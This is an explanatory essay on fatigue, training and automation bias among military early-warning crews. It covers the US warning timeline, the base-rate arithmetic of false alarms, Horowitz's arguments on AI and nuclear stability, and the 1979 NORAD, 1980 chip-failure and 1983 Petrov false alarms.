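# Tired Operators and Trusted Machines: Human Error and Automation Bias in Military Early Warning

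## What early-warning crews do and how machines can mislead them

Military early warning means detecting and assessing a possible missile or air attack in time for leaders or air defenders to respond. It depends on sensors such as satellites and radars, computers that turn sensor signals into alarms, and operators on watch, who confirm, question or reject those alarms. An operator can err by confirming a false alarm, which is a warning of an attack that is not happening, or by contributing to a miss, which is a real attack that nobody detects or that someone detects and dismisses.

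Operators get tired, come under great stress and sometimes lack training, which gives militaries a reason to hand more work to software. But people who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, and a machine that is nearly always right can still be wrong about an attack. How much each concern matters depends on what a crew does after an alarm and how long it has to do it. The United States' nuclear warning system is a useful example because former officers and released documents have described it in some detail.

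### From launch to leader

A long-range missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to shore might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out minute by minute how handling a warning would use up the 30 minutes. His timeline is an unofficial estimate.

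About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust plume. The engines burn for four to seven minutes. Today's satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, but older accounts refer to the Defense Support Program, whose last two satellites the Space Force retired in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). The data go immediately to crews at several command centres, including the Pentagon, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America.

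By minute four, the crews at NORAD and Strategic Command must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. That gives them about three minutes with the data. If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the President and bring advisers onto a conference call. At about minute nine, the head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the possible responses. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15, and computers then update the predicted points of impact. The President must choose a response by about minute 17 if American land-based missiles are to leave their silos before the first warheads land at around minute 27. The launches would begin at minute 22.

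Estimates of how long the President would have to decide vary. Blair's timeline leaves about seven minutes, during which briefers would still be adding information. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best, because he counts only the time left after officials have established that the attack is real. All these figures assume the President wants to fire before the warheads arrive. The President could also wait, since submarines would probably survive, but the crew would still have to make its first report at minute four.

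A 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the government released in redacted form, describes the crew's work in more detail. Newer orders may have replaced it, but Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that the basic design still holds. The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a launch against background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means working out whether the missile's path threatens anything the United States wants to protect. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. Commanders can adjust the rate of mistaken reports, but according to the instruction the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

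Senior officers confer by telephone, at rising levels of alarm. A missile display conference is routine. A threat assessment conference is an emergency measure, one level below the missile attack conference, which brings in the President. Very few events reach that level. In figures that Hayes reproduces from a 1985 thesis, covering years when routine conferences multiplied, only six events led to a threat assessment conference. A declassified record from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes such documents, describes one Cold War case. The Soviet Union had launched two missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference and closed it five minutes later, when it became clear that both missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.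 The launches were real and no equipment had failed, but it had been too early to tell where the missiles were going.

### Why crews want two kinds of sensor

The United States seeks to confirm warnings through "two independent information sources using different physical principles", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes them, a practice the military calls dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite measures heat, while a radar measures radio waves that bounce back from an object. Radar can help rule out sunlight that looks like a rocket plume to a heat sensor, because sunlight returns no echo, and the satellite can help rule out space debris, which returns an echo but has no plume. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts that on 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo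 in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference.

Suppose that a satellite system alone produces a convincing false attack on one watch in 1,000, and a radar does the same. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same watch only once in a million watches. That benefit disappears if they share a cause. For example, a fault in a computer that handles both streams of data could put the same false attack on both displays, and the crew would then learn nothing new from the second reading. Two infrared satellites that view one plume from different angles can locate a missile better than a single satellite can, and the 2011 instruction calls for that kind of coverage in theatre warning. But both satellites rely on the same physical principle, so some sources of stray heat could cause false readings on both.

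Accounts differ on when a second sensor must confirm a detection. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which crews state their confidence at minute four and the radars detect nothing before minute ten. *Defensive Watch* (1985), written by an Air Force officer for Air & Space Forces Magazine, suggests how both could be partly right. Satellites usually gave the first indication, and no significant action followed until a second source had verified it, unless one source provided early and substantial evidence. If that is still the practice, a crew's first judgment rests on one kind of sensor, when an error by the software or the operator is hardest to catch.

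### What computers already did, and what people still do

Automation in this field is much older than machine learning. In the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked early-warning systems to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). In 1972 NORAD began to connect its warning systems through computers at its Colorado headquarters, according to the National Security Archive. By 1985 sensors sent launch data to NORAD automatically, and the newer radars calculated launch times and impact points.

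The steps are much the same now. Software compares incoming signals with preset thresholds for heat or trajectory shape, and raises an alert when a signal exceeds them. It joins successive detections into a track, an estimate of one object's path, and uses the track to work out where and when the missile will land. Other programs compare the result with intelligence databases to assess whether the alert is likely to be genuine. All of this can run on fixed rules and the physics of ballistic flight. Developers have been working to add machine learning to these steps since about 2024.

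People judge the warnings. In 1985 the operator of a Pave Paws radar, one of the large coastal radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles, included a personal statement of confidence in each report. NORAD's command director spoke with sensor sites around the world and then told the other command centres whether a launch was a threat. The 2011 instruction required operators at the units that warn American forces overseas to take two separate actions, such as pressing a release button twice, before a missile report went out. In a crisis or war the site commander could reduce this to one action, so the safeguard against slips could disappear when they were most likely. The instruction calls a released report of an event that did not occur a "false report" and an operator's failure to report a missile a "mission failure".

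Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes the systems as semi-automated, with operators who interpret the information and assess the threat. She adds that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation, which software may lack. Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens, and the wording covers the information that reaches the President as well as the launch order. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this arrangement gives a false sense of security if people take it as a protection in itself. Her objection applies to early warning because the crew at minute four is mostly looking at a picture that software has assembled. A person's approval adds protection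 only if it is based on evidence other than the machine's own output, for example from a call to a radar site, and not just on a second look at the same alert.

### The same task with less time

Crews on warships and at missile batteries also watch a screen of tracks and decide whether any of them is an attack, usually with less time. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so a ship that first detects it 75 kilometres away has five minutes before it is overhead. The crew can query the aircraft's identity by radio (identification friend or foe, or IFF), but silence or a garbled answer does not prove that the aircraft is hostile.

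Missiles aimed at forces in a theatre of war have short flight times, so the 2011 instruction puts speed ahead of certainty in warning of them, even though this means more false reports. A false report may send soldiers to shelter for no reason. Strategic warning of attack on North America is supposed to be unambiguous. If the President received a false report of such an attack, it could contribute to a nuclear launch.

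Air-defence crews' record is valuable because the nuclear record is one-sided. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so nuclear-warning crews have produced false alarms but have never had the chance to miss such an attack. Air-defence crews have met real attackers, harmless aircraft and friendly ones, and have made fatal mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from two American systems: Patriot, the Army's ground-based air-defence missile, and Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system. However, an air-defence crew can fire on its own commander's order, whereas a nuclear-warning crew reports to people who can still doubt the warning. Air-defence cases are therefore better evidence of how people misread a display under pressure than of how often a misreading would lead to nuclear war.

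### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an operator might accept the software's report of an attack while staff at a radar site report by telephone that the sky is empty. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms that the resulting mistakes usually take. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, as when the software labels a satellite launch as a missile bound for Alaska and the operator releases the warning. In an omission error, a person misses an event because the machine gave no alert. A low-flying cruise missile might fall below the software's threshold, for example, and an operator waiting for the alarm might never look at the faint trace on the radar.

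Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. An operator who stops comparing the software's tracks with the raw sensor data after they have matched for months has become complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They concluded that it overlaps with automation bias and that both affect experts as well as novices.

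The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. After a week of false tracks, an operator might dismiss a true one on instinct, even though the software has the better record. Trusting machines less is therefore not always safer. Kahn gives the example of the Navy, which tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer controls the aircraft more reliably.

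A crew needs calibration, a match between how far its members trust a system and how accurate the system is. A well-calibrated crew might accept the software's reading of a launch from a familiar test range, but telephone a radar site when the satellite is pointed towards the sun. Calibration is hard because a system's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its attack warnings. Suppose that the software misreads one foreign launch in 10,000 as an attack. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which handles the satellite data. At 20 a shift, the software would give one false attack warning in about 500 shifts, and operators would have good reason to think it excellent. But real attacks are so much rarer that nearly all of its attack warnings would be false.

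### Fatigue, stress and lack of training

People also make errors that machines don't cause, and "human error" covers several different problems. Fatigue builds up over long hours, night work and lost sleep. It slows people down and makes lapses of attention more likely, so in early warning it typically causes late responses or missed signals. In a related problem, the vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. Hours of watching for something that almost never happens can cause this even in someone who arrived well rested.

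Acute stress begins with the alarm. A wide-awake operator may still fix on one explanation, or hear what he or she expects in an ambiguous report, which can cause a false alarm as easily as a miss. Lack of training is a separate problem. A calm, rested operator may not know what a faulty sensor looks like on the screen or whom to call about it. Experience of ordinary shifts does not fully solve this, because they include no attacks. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* urges the US military to train its attack-warning operators for actual surprise.

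Fatigue and poor training need different remedies. Shorter watches help a tired crew but do not help an untrained one. Software can watch for rare signals without tiring, so it is a natural remedy for fatigue but a weaker one for poor training. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which a little familiarity with a technology led people to overrate it, and an operator who does not know how the software fails is less likely to notice when it does. Time pressure, workload and stress can increase or reduce automation bias, so a crew that uses a decision aid sensibly in a quiet exercise may use it differently in the three minutes after a real alarm.

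## The argument for relying less on tired or undertrained operators

A military whose operators make mistakes because they are tired or poorly trained can give them more rest and training, or it can rely on them less. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), an article about nuclear weapons, briefly makes the case for relying on them less. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office until 2024, writes that "tired, angry, or undertrained humans make mistakes that cost lives" and that algorithms might improve performance by reducing reliance on people.

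He offers this as one of several reasons to doubt that AI will make nuclear war more likely, and he does not propose to take crews off watch. Lowther and McGiffin went further in 2019, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts, arguing that the United States might need an automated, AI-based system to respond to a nuclear attack.

### Horowitz's reasoning

People make many errors in war. An algorithm does not get tired or angry, so it avoids some causes of those errors. It improves performance only if it introduces fewer errors than it prevents, which is why Horowitz writes that algorithms "might" help.

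Horowitz also argues that faster missiles leave leaders less time between launch and impact, and that software could restore some of that time by recognising a launch sooner. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment (System 1) and slow, deliberate judgment (System 2). With more time, a leader could rely more on System 2 and would feel less pressure to fire because of a false warning.

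Blair's timeline suggests that even instant software would save American crews only the three minutes or so before their first report. It could not make the radars detect the missiles sooner, because the missiles must first climb into view. The crew also uses those three minutes to check the alarm. Skipping the check would give the President more time to consider the warning, but the warning would be less likely to be true. Faster software helps more if the crew uses the time saved on calculations to telephone a radar site.

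Horowitz also asks why any military would automate early warning completely. Militaries "want their systems to work" and test them strictly. In the United States, the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has been a major obstacle to adopting it. Leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates, and militaries like full control of weapons that can cause mass destruction. Horowitz concludes that militaries have strong incentives not to hand full control to machines and to train early-warning operators against automation bias. This conclusion is compatible with his point about tired people if software does more of the watching and calculating while a trained person still judges whether an alarm is real.

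A military that wants a system to work may still field one that doesn't. Horowitz considers the objection that armed forces already run computer networks with well-known security holes. He answers that such a network works well unless someone hacks it, whereas an algorithm could also fail because its training data were poor. This difference is a good reason for militaries to be more careful with algorithms, but it doesn't show that they will be.

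He was less confident in an earlier paper with two colleagues, *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green 2019). They describe a dilemma identified by the political scientist Scott Sagan: nuclear forces must always be ready to launch and must never launch by accident, and no organisation can fully guarantee both. They think the safety record of nuclear operations gives some reason to doubt that bureaucracies will manage the risks of automation well. Safety also requires sacrifices of time, money and operational effectiveness, including for operators' rest and training. If a military has tired and undertrained crews because it would not make those sacrifices, there is little reason to expect it to make them to test the replacement software carefully.

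### Where the claim about human error comes from

Horowitz supports his remark about tired people with one reference, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020) by Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University. Jensen reviews what states have said about whether the law of armed conflict requires a person to select and engage targets. He finds no consensus and concludes that the law does not currently require it. He wants states to keep developing weapons that use machine learning because such weapons may comply with the law better and protect people in new ways. His companion article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), repeats his conclusion that the legal standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible".

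That standard could be useful in early warning because it is based on an arrangement's results. But Jensen's argument is about who may legally choose a target, so it cannot establish how often tired warning officers make mistakes.

The evidence about soldiers is better. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations killed or injured civilians. Some followed from deliberate decisions that the military gain outweighed the harm, but in the vast majority, people had missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for combatants. Human error in war is therefore common and deadly, but these totals do not separate errors caused by fatigue from those caused by bad information, and an algorithm with the same bad information might have made the same mistakes.

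Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and keeps emotion under control. He cites research in which performance on a task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by 25% for each day without sleep. In another study, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. Most of his evidence concerns combat. A warning crew works in shifts at a command centre, so anger should matter much less and nobody should be going days without sleep, but night work and sudden stress are still problems.

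Heller also cites 1995 experiments in which Patriot operators had to decide whether to attack aircraft that appeared on their screens one at a time. Some of the information about each aircraft was misleading, and the operators were more likely to rely on it the earlier it appeared. Psychologists call this anchoring, and more sleep would not obviously prevent it. The finding supports giving operators some kind of help, but it also suggests a danger in decision aids. If the software's verdict is the first thing an operator sees, a wrong verdict could affect how the operator interprets everything that follows.

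In 2019, Horowitz and his colleagues noted that automation had improved safety and reliability in airliners and nuclear power plants. They thought it could also help early-warning operators find both threats and false cues in large amounts of data, and so reduce false alarms. But they called many of these gains speculative. Rule-based automation works best in predictable settings and often does badly in new ones, and few situations would be as new as a nuclear attack.

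The people who supply software with data can also introduce errors. The same paper describes VRYAN, a program the KGB developed to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive military superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted what the leaders already believed. The program's assessments then strengthened those beliefs, and the leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have found its numbers especially convincing.

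Some critics, including Bo (2025), an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, think it is a mistake to compare human error with machine error. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that because people use these weapons, the fair comparison is between people who use an autonomous system and people who use an older one. For early warning, this means comparing a crew that has the new software with a similar crew that has the old software. A program could beat tired operators in a laboratory and still make a crew perform worse if the crew stopped checking it.

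In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), his reply to critics, Heller says that his argument is empirical and that any state wanting to use an autonomous weapon has the burden of showing that the weapon does better than people. That rule is reasonable for warning software too, although it would be hard to meet.

### Other reasons to automate

States also have reasons to automate that would remain even if every operator were rested and expert. One is the speed of war. If conventional forces use AI to move and strike faster, a government may fear losing before it has time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could push states towards launching on warning, or towards giving commanders advance authority to launch. Either policy would make an error by a warning crew more dangerous.

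Autocratic rulers have another reason to automate, since they often worry that their own forces will disobey or overthrow them. Software could reduce the number of people between the ruler and a launch. Horowitz notes that a ruler who wants to control everything may not want to delegate to a machine either, but he suspects that distrust of people could prove stronger. An officer who questions alarms protects the country against false ones, but a nervous ruler may see that independent judgment as disloyalty and automate to remove it.

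Of the reasons to automate, Horowitz gives most weight to a country's doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. A country that is sure of its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can wait while its crews check a warning. A country that fears losing its weapons on the ground needs faster warning and may accept less reliable software to get it. Horowitz therefore expects automation to tempt North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more than the United States.

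Former Soviet officers have said that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, once someone activated it in a crisis, would monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions. If it detected them and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. According to Horowitz and colleagues, its purpose was to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would follow even if they were dead. Automating one part of a nuclear force might therefore give people in another part more time to think, though it also creates a new way for an accident to lead to a launch.

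### Three periods of trust

Horowitz accepts that there are logical arguments both for and against AI in nuclear systems. He suggests that each side may be right at a different time, depending on how well a technology works and how well people think it works. He divides the technology's history into three periods.

In the automation bias period, the technology is new and people expect too much of it. Horowitz's example is a driver who follows a map application off a bridge. A warning crew in this period might believe that its software misreads one launch in 100,000 when it misreads one in 10,000, and so check it too little. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous period for nuclear stability.

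In the trust gap period, people trust a technology less than they should because accidents and disappointments have made them wary, even though it has kept improving. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading and repeating rifles. In early warning, a crew might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.

In the calibrated period, people have enough knowledge and experience for their expectations to match what the technology can do. Horowitz thinks that educating operators and the officials who receive their reports can bring this period about sooner. But he makes an exception for early warning, where a small trust gap might be useful because a crew that slightly underrates good software will keep checking it.

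The order of the periods is uncertain. In 2019 Horowitz and his colleagues described nearly the reverse, with people slow to trust a machine but more willing to give up their own judgment once they believe it works. The complacent operator of the previous section fits the 2019 account better, because months of correct tracks made that operator stop looking. Both accounts could be true. An institution may be too enthusiastic about a new system when buying it, while individual operators start out sceptical and grow too trusting. If so, experience alone would not teach operators how much to trust a system, especially in nuclear warning, where they see many peaceful launches and no attacks.

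Horowitz says researchers can hardly make even a weak empirical claim yet about the effect of algorithms on nuclear stability. He calls the three-period model notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations. He says researchers will have to learn in the years ahead whether insecure states really will automate more. Horowitz (2020), in a talk also called *A Stable Nuclear Future*, had listed earlier detection and reliability for US Strategic Command as "theoretical benefits" of autonomous early warning. He set these against the loss of human judgment and the risk that brittle algorithms would cause false alarms.

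### How good would the machine have to be?

An illustrative calculation shows what is at stake in replacing an operator. Suppose one event in 1,000,000 is an attack, where an event is anything that the sensors pick up and the software assesses. Suppose the machine catches every attack but raises a false alarm on one event in 10,000. A million events would then produce one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

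Suppose an operator now checks each alarm against other evidence and, for now, that the operator always confirms a real attack. A rested operator wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, and a tired one confirms five. A third operator is rested but complacent, and accepts half of all alarms without examining them.

| Who handles the alarms | False warnings passed on per million events | Chance that a warning passed on is real | False-alarm rate at which a machine alone would do as well |
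|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rested operator who checks every alarm | 1 | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Tired operator who checks every alarm | 5 | 17% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Rested operator who accepts half unexamined | About 50 | 2% | About 1 in 20,000 |

Horowitz's premise holds in this example, since the tired operator passes on five times as many false warnings as the rested one. But the complacent operator passes on about 50 times as many, so fatigue does much less damage here than failing to check. Even a warning that the tired operator passes on is far more believable than one from the machine alone.

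The military would need a machine with 100 times fewer false alarms that still caught every attack to replace a rested operator without any loss. Replacing a tired operator would require 20 times fewer false alarms, and replacing a complacent one would require a machine only about twice as good. A military that let its crews become complacent could therefore correctly find that they were adding very little and conclude that it no longer needed them, even though it could gain much more by persuading them to start checking again.

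Suppose instead that the military buys the machine with 100 times fewer false alarms and keeps the rested operator. If the operator keeps checking alarms as before, a confirmed warning now has a 99% chance of being real. But if automation bias leads the operator to accept every alarm, the chance is 50%, the same as when the operator checked the old machine's alarms.

These figures depend on the operator's check being independent of the software. A rested operator who sees only the software's processed picture could still confirm most of the false alarms. Access to different evidence would help with this, but more rest would not.

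It would also be hard to show that a machine was good enough to replace the rested operator. By a standard statistical rule, testers who wanted 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below one in 1,000,000 would need about three million harmless events without a false alarm. Hayes gives 20 missile launches a shift as the upper figure for Buckley. At that rate, a test that counted only launches would take 150,000 shifts, or more than a century at three shifts a day. Sensors pick up many things besides missiles, and testers can simulate more events, but a simulation tests only for the sources of error that somebody thought to include.

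### When an operator dismisses a real attack

The examples so far assume that operators never reject a real attack. Suppose the tired operator instead dismisses five real attacks in 100, perhaps because years of false alarms have made another one seem the most likely explanation. The chance that a confirmed warning is real barely changes, falling from 17% to 16%, so that figure is a poor guide to this kind of error. A better measure compares the false alarms the operator stops with the real attacks the operator dismisses. Over a million events, the tired operator stops 95 false alarms and has a 5% chance of dismissing the one real attack, which comes to 1,900 false alarms stopped for every real attack dismissed.

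Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each error. For the United States, mistaking a false alarm for an attack could contribute to a nuclear launch. Dismissing a real attack could prevent the President from firing land-based missiles before they were destroyed, but the radars would give the crews another chance to notice the attack, and the submarines would probably survive. On those assumptions, even a tired operator is well worth having. A country with few weapons and no reliable submarines might disagree. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack, while American officials worried more about a false alarm.

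A real machine could also miss an attack, though the one in the example never does. Only a person looking at the underlying sensor data would then have a chance of noticing the attack. A tired operator is less likely to notice it than a rested one, and a military that has removed its operators would have nobody to notice it.

The argument for relying less on tired operators is much stronger in air defence during a war than in nuclear warning, because attacks are more common. Suppose that a ship in a war zone has the same machine and the same tired operator, but one track in 100 is an attacker. A million tracks would include 10,000 attackers and produce about 99 false alarms. The operator would stop 94 of the false alarms but dismiss 500 real attacks. Even so, one of those 94 false alarms could have been triggered by an airliner with several hundred people on board.

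## False warnings of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Operators can stop most false alarms by checking them against other evidence. Records of three Cold War episodes show how crews did this and how people helped cause some of the alarms.

Automated warning systems produced false alarms from early on. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. By 1979 NORAD was replacing its computers with a system called 427M, which came to include 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress. NORAD's computers automatically passed attack warnings to other command centres, so an error in Colorado could reach Nebraska and Washington before anyone had looked at it.

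### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote an account for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, Brown wrote, officers at all three places had begun to notice discrepancies. The warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and working radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display.

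The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, and its members judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. They did not involve the President. *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history note, reports that NORAD itself took eight minutes to reach that judgment. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the President's airborne command post had left without him.

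Accounts disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had a reason to be reassuring, but he was writing within two weeks of the event, and later authors may have confused it with the June 1980 false warning, when bomber crews did board their aircraft.

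### How the explanation changed

Pentagon briefers led reporters to believe that someone at NORAD had loaded an exercise tape into the wrong computer. UPI (2019) was still repeating that version 40 years later. Brown told Carter, more vaguely, that a test attack scenario had entered the live display by accident. In late November the State Department told NATO allies that the false warning occurred because part of a test tape was transmitted by mistake.

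In December NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had been testing software on the 427M computers because their request for a separate test computer had failed for "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

NORAD's review board then spent four months investigating the failure. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that the board could not reproduce it, though it involved a device called a message generator and recorder. In his letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. Official accounts later became more definite again. In June 1980 Brown said that that month's alarms, unlike the 1979 one, could not be traced to improper test procedures, and the GAO audit also attributed the 1979 alarm to procedural errors.

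The claim that a careless operator loaded the wrong tape is therefore unproven. People still played a large part in the alarm, but a better-rested night shift would not have prevented it. Some people ran simulated attacks on computers that were also used to detect real ones, and others declined to pay for an alternative.

Test data entered the warning system again within months. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In an attached memo, a senior Pentagon official instead attributes the mistake to someone in Colorado who gave the Australian station the wrong order. Staff recognised both errors at once. On 6 March it helped that the testers had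 told everyone involved 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open.

### June 1980: the wrong number of missiles

Hardware faults caused the next false alarms. False missiles appeared on three days, and the number varied between command centres. The table combines the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, with the NORAD chronology in Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*.

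| Date | Strategic Air Command, Nebraska | Pentagon | Alternate command centre, Maryland | NORAD, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 for six seconds | None | 9,000, briefly | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; later 2,020 | 200, then 220 that had "already impacted" | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

Nobody acted on the six-second display of 28 May. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed the first two false missiles. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a two-man Senate inquiry, the command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, less than two minutes after the false display began. His instructions required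 this on any indication of attack because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. The head of Strategic Air Command later ordered the engines off.

Officers at every command centre concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and the displays differed between centres. The episode still lasted 32 minutes. When false missiles reached the Pentagon's screens, its duty officer convened a missile display conference. NORAD called the information false. The duty officer then escalated to a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat.

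A threat assessment conference was a cue to protect the command system, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the alarm false. The President's airborne command post taxied into position near Washington but did not take off.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time the Pentagon went no further than a missile display conference. NORAD formally rejected the warning after about three and a half minutes, although Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to stand down. Sending crews to their bombers because of a fault that engineers were trying to reproduce is hard to defend, but the controller's instructions made no exception for a warning that was probably false.

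Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the errors they were sending out, because their own screens received data by another route. Stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the six reported on 6 June. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip caused the alarms, but people had designed a test message that one broken part could turn into a warning of nuclear attack.

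A famous story probably describes the same night. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote that Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the President, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers much better. If Gates's story is right, the White House heard the false numbers before it heard any doubts about them, even though officers at every command centre had those doubts within minutes.

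### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had much less to go on than the American officers, who could compare one set of data with another. Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in charge of the shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the satellite system as "newly inaugurated". It watched American missile fields at a shallow angle to make rising missiles stand out against the darkness of space. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile field lined up so that sunlight glinted off high clouds, and the computer mistook the glint for a missile launch.

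A siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. After about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had never been certain, and put the odds of a real attack at about even.

He gave several reasons in interviews with The Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The warning had passed almost 30 layers of automatic checks, which seemed to him too good to be true. Operators looking for visible signs of the missiles had found none, and ground radars had not detected any missiles.

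The lack of radar confirmation was a weak reason, because the radars could not see over the horizon and would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. His argument about the number of missiles was stronger, but it depended on a guess about American plans. It would also have been useless at NORAD in 1979, where the data came from a simulated mass attack and showed 1,400 missiles, about as many as a real one might involve. For anyone training operators today, his distrust of the system is the most useful of these reasons, because it came from knowing how the system worked.

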